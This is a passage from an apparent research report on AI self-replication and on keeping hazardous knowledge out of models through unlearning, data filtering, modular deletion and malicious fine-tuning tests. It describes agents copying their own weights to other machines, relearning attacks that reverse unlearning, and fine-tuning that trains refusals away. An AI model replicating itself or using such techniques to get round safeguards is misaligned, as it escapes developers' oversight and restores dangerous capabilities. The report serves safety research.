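The Palisade results support the same conclusion. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4 because it was better at transferring files and getting software to work, which developers train models to do for ordinary customers. Palisade's researchers say the improvement closely follows gains in hacking and coding, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, but better hacking cannot explain it, because Opus 4 had already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs.

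Some differences between models are still unexplained. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 came out about a month apart, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Pro. Yet it produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6. Hidden reluctance or weakness at a single step could explain part of the gap. Nobody has compared success on the full chain with general capability scores across a large group of current models, so it is unclear whether gaps like this are common.

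On this evidence, copying and installing a model takes only ordinary agent skills. Replication as a whole could still vary partly independently of general capability, because it also includes breaking into well-defended machines, stealing guarded weights and using deception to pass identity checks, which a model has little reason to practise in ordinary work. A developer might therefore make replication harder by withholding training in those skills, but it probably could not remove the copying ability without also making the model worse at managing ordinary software.

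## Removing hazardous knowledge after training

Few users need a model that knows the details of past biological weapons programmes. Such specialised knowledge may be easier to remove than a general skill like installing and copying software, which AI agents use in everyday work. Unlearning is meant to erase hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Researchers can compare the model before and after unlearning to test directly whether this knowledge can be removed without reducing general capability.

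### How RMU works

The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced it together with the WMDP test. Newer methods have improved on RMU, but researchers still use it as the standard baseline.

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next word. RMU retrains three layers so that the activations become useless when the text is hazardous and stay the same when it is ordinary. Li and colleagues used biology papers and material about hacking as the hazardous texts, and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary ones.

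Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here has two terms:

loss = forget loss + w × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous texts

retain loss = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over ordinary texts

Here h(x) is the activations of the model in training at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is those of the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. The forget loss shrinks as all hazardous texts produce the same meaningless activations. The retain loss grows as the activations on ordinary text move away from the original model's. The weight w sets the balance between the two losses. For Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, w was 1,200, so an average squared shift of 0.01 on ordinary text added 12 to the loss.

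The first version of Li and colleagues' method pushed the activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance of the subject. They later found that it worked by making the activations larger and that a random direction did just as well, so RMU does not find and delete individual facts.

These are the scores before and after RMU on WMDP and on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Random guessing gets 25% in every column.

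| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU cut the above-chance portion of the biology score by 82 to 89%, that of the cybersecurity score by 79 to 84% and that of the MMLU score by 3 to 4%. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them left the biology score at 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by 7 points.

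Li and colleagues did not train the models on the test questions, so unlearning did not just remove the answers to those questions. They also had 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. Chemistry scores fell by 3 points at most, but Li and colleagues had not tried to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to general capabilities.

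After RMU, Yi-34B still answered 70.6% of MMLU questions correctly but did far worse on hazardous biology questions than a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which gets about 55% of them right. WMDP scores and general capability therefore don't have to go together, at least on exam questions, even though they were closely correlated among the models of 2024.

### Damage to related subjects

The small change in the MMLU average hides large losses in the subjects closest to the hazards.

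| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% → 25.9% | 65.0% → 45.0% | 68.1% → 63.2% | 50.0% → 49.0% |
| Yi-34B | 57.2% → 22.3% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0% → 34.3% | 80.0% → 58.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% | 64.0% → 67.0% |

MMLU's virology and computer security questions are ordinary student exam questions. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B fell to about the level of guessing in virology. Yi-34B lost 35 points in virology and 38 in computer security, but if all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, those two losses would lower the average by only 1.3 points.

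The damage is worst in the subjects closest to the hazardous material and much smaller in college biology and college computer science, which are a little further from it. We should expect this if a model handles hazardous and ordinary virology in much the same way. A question about how a common virus reproduces and a question about a dangerous one may produce similar activations, in which case a method that scrambles the activations for one will also scramble them for the other. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to what they represent, when different pieces of knowledge occupy overlapping parts of the model.

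RMU's ordinary text consisted only of Wikipedia articles, which gave little information about which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts for this purpose, but they found that unlearning worked better without them, because a model trained on closely related material tended to relearn the hazardous knowledge. Protecting ordinary biology therefore also protected some hazardous biology. This is good evidence that the two are linked inside the model and that RMU is not just imprecise.

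Removing a harmless subject can also damage knowledge of a related one. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove law from Zephyr-7B, the model's law score fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and its jurisprudence score, which they wanted to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered the economics score from 60.2% to 27.3% but the econometrics score by only 4 points. Even for harmless subjects, then, the loss of related knowledge depends on which subjects are involved.

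Later methods are somewhat more precise. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reaches lower WMDP scores than RMU with slightly higher MMLU scores. *RepSelect* (2026) predicts which changes to the model would disrupt unrelated knowledge and blocks them. It checks whole rows and columns of parameters at a time, because checking them one by one misses many of the disruptive changes. These improvements suggest that some of the damage in 2024 came from imprecise methods, but they don't show how much of it better methods can avoid.

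### Whether the knowledge is gone

A low WMDP score does not show that a model has lost the knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model is running. It lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, with a loss of less than one point on MMLU. The method changes no parameters, so everything the model had learned was still in its weights.

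Li and colleagues found some early evidence that RMU does more than change a model's outputs. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations did barely better than chance at identifying the correct answers. An automated search for prompts to extract hazardous answers failed on the unlearned Yi-34B, though it quickly succeeded on the original. But they also found that further training on hacking texts restored a model's cybersecurity score, and they acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than it erases it. They designed RMU for models that stay on a developer's servers, where outsiders can't retrain them freely.

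Researchers who examined the internals of the unlearned models came to a similar view. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, RMU works mostly by adding meaningless activations when the topic is hazardous, which makes the model's output incoherent. Removing these activations restored most of the coherence and much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge, so RMU also has some deeper effect. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues give a theoretical account of the shallow effect, in which pushing the activations toward a random direction lowers the model's confidence in its next word.

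Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the distinction between hiding and removing a precise form. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing or deduction, such as whether an organisation dates from 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the answer if the unlearned parameters would look the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. In mathematical terms, the parameters and the answer share no information:

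I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the original set of parameters, U(θ) is the set after unlearning, and Y is the answer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They gave unlearned models limited further training on some of the facts that the models should have lost, then asked about others that don't follow from the first group. A model from which the facts were really gone would still have to guess. They measured

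recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after further training / accuracy of the original model after the same training.

The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with RMU and two other methods. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that recovered nothing would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42% (25/60). A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

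In one experiment on the dates of historical events, most of the dates came back even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material they wanted to keep fell to 25%. Two of the methods did better on facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning, with recovery rates below 35%. Tests that use recently added facts can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining. The results cover only facts, because it is hard to divide a skill such as programming into independent pieces and test whether one piece comes back without training on it.

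Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training, which is not meant to remove knowledge. They used Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions and 58.1% on MMLU in their tests.

| Method | WMDP biology after the method | WMDP biology after limited further training | MMLU after the method |
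|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 49.7% |

RMU did the least damage to general knowledge, but it was also the easiest to reverse. Further training removed 94% of its effect, more than it removed from refusal training, and about half of NPO's. Most of the score came back even when this training used texts with little connection to the hazardous knowledge. Those texts could not have taught the model the answers, so it must have kept them.

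*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that RMU becomes easier to reverse as models grow, and that its disadvantage relative to filtering the training data increases. The study used medical text as a harmless stand-in for hazardous material. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took about two-thirds as much training text as restoring medical ability to a model trained without whole medical documents, and about a thirteenth as much as for a model trained without individual medical tokens. If the trend continues to much larger models, unlearning would be least durable in the largest ones, where durability matters most.

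Relearning mainly threatens open-weight models, because a developer that keeps a model on its own servers controls any further training and can apply unlearning again afterwards. This evidence suggests that the exam knowledge WMDP tests can be separated from general performance, but that further training can restore it after unlearning with 2024 methods.

### Distilling a model into a new one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated why lost abilities return so quickly. In one experiment, they trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster, because its parameters still held most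 of what it had learned.

A third model, starting from random parameters, also learned to copy the English-only outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ greatly in how fast they learn an ability, depending on the parameters they started from.

One possible remedy is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). If a developer applies unlearning to the teacher and then distils it into a fresh student, the student should pick up only the abilities that the teacher still shows. In tests where the unwanted ability was Korean, or multiplication and division, students made this way relearned it much more slowly than models with unlearning alone, and some were almost as slow as models trained without the unwanted material.

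Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

starting parameters = (1 − m) × teacher's parameters + m × s × random noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when m is 0, and from scratch when m and s are both 1. Higher values of m destroy more of the hidden knowledge but require more training to restore the useful abilities. At its strongest setting, the method made the hidden knowledge as hard to relearn as it was for a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining would take. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a developer to classify all of it.

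For a large model, this takes far more compute than RMU, which needs at most a few hundred training steps. Training the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations, and 60 to 80% of that is 5 to 7 × 10²². Even with 500 steps of 100,000 tokens each, RMU would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer.

Distillation may take even more compute than this, because Lee and colleagues counted only the student's training steps, and the teacher also has to process the text to produce outputs for the student to imitate. Running a model takes about a third as much compute as training it on the same text. For a teacher of the same size, that would raise the 60 to 80% figure to between 80 and 107%, and the main saving would be in labelling. The extra compute is much smaller for a developer who planned to distil the model anyway, as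 many do to make cheaper versions of their products.

The method has done less well on real hazardous knowledge. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP became harder to relearn. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some methods that need less compute offered a similar balance between durability and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used in pretraining. That is plausible, but testing it would require a full-length run.

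### The strongest results of 2026

Most newer methods try to make unlearning durable by fine-tuning the existing model in a different way, which takes far less compute than distillation. One of the best results comes from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. After plain NPO unlearning, the model scored 26%, and relearning raised this to 63%, about the original score. With the paper's additional protection, the same relearning brought the model to only 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports an improvement on Deeb and Roger's test. The models it compared had nearly identical scores before relearning, so the improvement doesn't come from a lower starting point.

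Making removal more durable can also reduce general performance. *SAUL* (2026) compared four methods on Zephyr-7B, each adjusted to bring WMDP scores down to about 25%. Three of them left MMLU scores of around 54%. The fourth, designed specifically to resist relearning, left only 41.4%, about 17 points below the original model. Some of the other three also aim to resist relearning, so this loss is not inevitable.

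All of these defences also have to withstand an attacker who keeps trying. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on hazardous biology and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings. Deeb and Roger had reported the same about an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning. A defence that does well against one attack, as in the 36% result for Zephyr-7B, may therefore do worse against a more persistent attacker. Zephyr-7B is also a small model from 2023, so these experiments are weak evidence of how durable the defences would be in a 2026 frontier model.

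### Rebuilding a hazard from harmless knowledge

Better methods may eventually make relearning as slow as learning for the first time. Barez, Fu and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that even then, a model could regain a dangerous capability without further training. A harmful ability usually depends on many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless on their own. A useful model has to keep those pieces, and a model that reasons well can recombine them. Barez and colleagues give chemical synthesis and hacking as examples, and warn that a model that doesn't know one route to a harmful substance might find another.

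A developer could keep a model from inferring dangerous knowledge from harmless facts by removing those facts too, but that might mean removing a whole field. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) concludes, for example, that erasing all of high school chemistry to rule out dangerous inferences would probably be excessive. If Barez and colleagues are right, a developer cannot remove such a hazard from a capable model without also making it noticeably worse at ordinary work.

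The argument is strongest for hacking. A program contains most of the information needed to find its weaknesses, and a good programmer can work out the rest by running it. Claude Opus 5 can write exploits even though Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model for cyber tasks. This fits the argument, but it is not a clean example of recomposition because the pretraining data still included text about computer security. The argument also applies to the copying stage of replication.

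The argument is weaker where a hazard depends on facts that nobody can deduce. A model can't deduce the year an organisation was founded, and its reasoning can't replace the result of an experiment it has never read about. Much of biology depends on such results, because living things are so complicated that scientists often have to try something to find out whether it works. Chemistry probably depends on them less, since general principles let chemists predict many reactions, though not all. Li and colleagues also think biology is a better candidate for unlearning than cybersecurity, because some hazardous biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little value for defence, while most knowledge of hacking is also useful to people who protect computers.

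Unlearning experiments so far are a poor test of whether a model can recompose removed knowledge from what it still knows. In the WMDP tests, the model picks an answer without reasoning at length first. RMU also makes a model incoherent when a hazardous topic comes up, so it could not reason its way to an answer even if it knew all the necessary facts.

A better test would use models that have really lost the hazardous knowledge but still do well in neighbouring subjects such as general virology. The models would need to vary in reasoning ability and have plenty of time for practical tasks in the hazardous domain. If Barez and colleagues are right, the stronger reasoners will recover much of the missing ability without further training. Their argument would be wrong for that hazard if even the strongest reasoners did no better on those tasks than the weak ones, while similar models with the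 hazardous knowledge intact succeeded.

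## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous documents before a developer first trains a model. Further training can quickly undo unlearning because much of the knowledge is still in the model's parameters, but a model never trained on the documents should have much less to recover. Filtering also allows a clean experiment, because researchers can train one model with the documents and an otherwise identical one without them.

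### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch under a $476,000 computing contract. They wanted the models trained on filtered data to lack the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers related to the hazard. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that evaluates the text as a whole. Because searching for words takes little compute, building and running both stages added only 0.83% to the compute used for training.

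The strong filter uses only the list of terms and removes every document the list flags. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training phase and 9.4% from a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter works the same way in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. A control model trained on the unfiltered data. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models got as much training as the control.

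| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard:** WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options never shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| **General:** academic knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

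Guessing scores 25% on both hazard tests. O'Brien and colleagues adapted these tests because WMDP is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the original biology questions. For the multiple-choice version, they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. For the other version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

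When the answer options were never shown together, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, their margin over guessing was 50 to 58% of the unfiltered model's, perhaps because some of the remaining questions can still be answered with test-taking tricks. Lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the lower scores, because extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points each, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

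The general scores barely changed, apart from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA that filtering out biology probably did not cause directly. At this size, a developer can greatly reduce a model's hazardous biology knowledge with little effect on its general performance.

The effect on ordinary biology is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tested biology knowledge separately with high school and college questions and describe filtering's effect on general capabilities as minor, but they claim no apparent loss only for subjects outside biology. The overall MMLU score is a poor guide, as it was after RMU, because only four of its 57 subjects are biological. Small differences in the score also arise for other reasons. A third filtered model, which used the classifier in both phases and so had less text removed, scored 43.9%, below the weak filter's 44.8%.

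Some loss would not be surprising, because the list of terms is crude. In one test it caught 98% of the hazard-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. The terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which are common in harmless research. A better classifier could keep more of this harmless text, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that ordinary engineering can improve it.

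### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested for relearning by training the models further on research papers related to the hazard. The filtered models resisted relearning for the full 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Training on harmless Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazard scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text.

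But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the tokens the models were trained on, and the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power, because creating WMDP and its document collections cost over $200,000 and producing text about real weapons would take rarer expertise. That difficulty would deter an amateur more than a government, and it matters less if the attacker can use published papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

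Other experiments found smaller advantages over unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best methods applied after training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing whole medical documents was only about 1.5 times as durable as the unlearning method RMU. Medicine is a much broader subject than the one removed in *Deep Ignorance*, and the models still knew biology, so they may have had more to build on when relearning medicine. The studies also used different models and standards for success, so the ratios are not directly comparable. For models of proteins, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering could be reversed with relatively few resources.

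### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic tried filtering out a wider range of material, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of recognising this material and chose a small language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples. This classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and they removed every document that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered datasets with the same number of documents.

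WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured from the 25% expected by guessing, the reduction is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

On the same measure, the Deep Ignorance filters removed 42 to 46% of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so there was little hazardous knowledge to remove. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method works, but not how it would affect a model with enough hazardous knowledge to be dangerous.

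Chen and colleagues tested ordinary biology and chemistry with MMLU questions and found no significant loss at the filtering threshold they chose. General knowledge, prose, code and mathematics did not drop significantly either. They observed that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt ordinary biology and chemistry. The loss in these two subjects therefore depends partly on how much hazardous knowledge the developer is willing to leave in.

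A developer can't rely on a filter's accuracy on test documents and has to train a model to find out whether the filter works. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on test documents that Anthropic had generated with a language model. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second stage, the filtered model scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones. They left relearning to future research.

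### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering has two practical problems. Hazardous documents that the filter misses affect the whole model, and a developer that also wants a version with the knowledge, for instance for vaccine researchers, has to train a second model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) kept the unwanted text in the training data but confined what the model learned from it to parameters they could delete afterwards. Most of the group worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

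They trained a model on English Wikipedia, treated biology as the unwanted subject, and reserved a small part of every layer for it. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters changed. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched those parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. On the remaining articles, all the parameters changed. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

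The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parameters hold most of the unwanted knowledge, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change them more than it changes the other parameters. In a smaller test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from about 1 million. If a filter had missed those 144 million tokens, they would have had their full effect on the model.

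On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of general knowledge. That general loss was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training compute. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, about the same as after filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU.

Shilov and colleagues treated all of biology as unwanted, so the model lost ordinary biology by design, and the experiment can't show whether hazardous biology can be separated from the rest. Their method reduced knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment less than filtering out those subjects along with biology did, but more than filtering out only the biology articles. The model had 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful WMDP score, so they measured how well it predicted text instead.

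*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the model for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model.

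They measured ability by comparison with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needs to reach the same accuracy at predicting text) / (its full training).

A ratio near 1 means the ability is intact, and a ratio of 0.1 means the model does only as well as the ordinary one did a tenth of the way through training. Deleting a module lowered the ratio for its subject about as much as filtering did, with little effect on general text. Deletion also held up under further training about as well as filtering did, though Roland and colleagues tested this with only about 0.5 million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

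The virology module learned from the whole virology literature, so deleting it also removes ordinary virology. The loss is easier to accept when the developer can leave the module on for a trusted laboratory. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will. It adds that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

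### Rare facts and common skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. They contrast such knowledge with tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any specific facts. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

By the same reasoning, filtering works better on facts than on skills. It works well when the documents that teach an ability are few and recognisable and the remaining documents don't teach the same thing. The details of a past weapons programme meet both conditions. If a filter removes every account of what the programme tried and what failed, a model can't learn those details from ordinary microbiology texts.

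Hacking meets neither condition. A filter can remove exploit code and articles about attacks, but a model also learns how software fails from manuals, bug reports, discussions between programmers and the code itself. Removing all of that would ruin the model's ability to program, but keeping it gives the model most of the practice it needs to find weaknesses.

Roland and colleagues' simplest experiment shows why even perfect filtering can leave much of an ability in place when similar material remains. They set aside four of the 48 topics in a collection of children's stories and trained each small filtered model on the other 44, plus at most one of the four. For stories about deadlines, a filtered model still had a compute ratio of 0.65, and GRAM reached 0.61. The filter had removed all the stories on that topic, but the model could still predict much of their text because it had learned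 grammar, vocabulary and plots from the other stories. The topic is harmless, though, and predicting a story is much easier than writing an exploit.

GRAM's cybersecurity results do not show whether leaving out hazardous knowledge makes a model worse at hacking. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity text. A model could become much worse at predicting security papers but remain nearly as good at finding software bugs. Testing this would require practical hacking tasks and a model large enough to attempt them.

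Biology draws on both knowledge of rare experimental results and the practical judgement that the Virology Capabilities Test measures. Filtering should remove the knowledge of rare results more easily, because a virologist who works out why a cell culture died mostly uses knowledge that also applies to harmless cultures. If a model were filtered as in Deep Ignorance, its score might therefore drop much more on WMDP than on practical tests.

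### Larger models

So far, filtering has had more effect in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters to know little about medicine. They then estimated how little compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model on medical text. For the largest model, the answer was about 1/30 of the compute when they removed whole documents, and less than 1/7,000 when they removed individual tokens. Medical exam scores fell to about chance, with only a slight loss in biology. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters.

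Larger filtered models still improve on the filtered subject, but the gap widens because they improve more slowly than unfiltered models. Suppose token filtering divided the effective compute of a much larger model, trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, by 7,000. The model would know about as much of the filtered subject as an ordinary model trained with 8.4 × 10²² operations, enough to train 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. With document filtering and a factor of 30, it would match an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, over 200 times as much. Both methods would work better than this if the factors kept growing with model size, but these estimates extrapolate far beyond 1.8 billion parameters.

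Hazardous documents that a filter misses may also matter more at larger scale. The main training phase in Deep Ignorance used about 410 million documents. If one in a thousand were hazardous and the filter caught 98% of those, it would miss about 8,200. In a dataset 30 times as large, it would miss about 246,000, ten times the number of papers in WMDP's collection of hazardous biology. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. That research found that the number of examples needed to affect a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous facts, larger models will need more accurate filters.

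Stronger models may also infer some of what the filter removed, a risk Barez and colleagues raise for unlearning. The Deep Ignorance models are a poor test of this because they answered questions without reasoning at length, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

Developers already filter the training data for some production models. Shilov and colleagues say the practice is spreading among frontier developers and cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, including OpenAI's paper on its open-weight gpt-oss models. But in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that the developers they knew of had not said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. No developer appears to have published a comparison of otherwise identical filtered and unfiltered models at frontier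 scale. The Deep Ignorance models each took about 3 × 10²² operations to train, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the compute in the example above.

### Models that can look things up

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

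Many AI agents can search the web and add what they find to their prompts. When a filtered model can search, its hazard score depends less on what it learned in training and more on how well it searches, reads and reasons. These are general skills, so its score with search could rise with general capability even if its score without search stayed low.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a search tool may add little danger, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This is convincing for their test, because they designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert to answer from the abstract. It is less convincing for a model that can find dozens of papers, notice where they disagree and combine them into a plan. But search can't supply facts that nobody has published, and it may be a poor substitute for practical knowledge that experts rarely write down. The test also doesn't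 show that a filtered model with search would match an unfiltered one on a long project, where it would first have to know what to look for.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped the models resist answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But none of the defences worked when the models were trained further on hazardous papers and then asked questions with the abstract in the prompt.

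A company that runs its own model can restrict what the model looks up. It could also filter hazardous knowledge out of the model and give only trusted users access to a database of that knowledge. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool or documents. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models become more capable.

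## Fine-tuning a model for one hazard

Unlearning and filtering lower a model's hazard score. A developer, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, can also try to raise the score as far as possible by fine-tuning the model for one hazard. If the hazard score rises a lot while general performance stays about the same, a general score measured at release will understate how dangerous the model can become.

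Two large experiments from 2025 fine-tuned models for specific hazards. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss for biology and for hacking, but the hacking score barely changed. A mostly British team trained models to change people's political opinions, and made a small model as persuasive as a much larger one.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so before the release OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who has technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have built such a model from scratch.

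The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the larger version of gpt-oss, with about 117 billion parameters. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its score on graduate-level science questions. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house collections, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained a separate version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

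The table compares the biology version with OpenAI's closed model o3, three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and human experts. Some of the expert baselines come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Within noise of all three | Above the baseline of about 20% |
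| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Mistakes in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the baseline of 54% |
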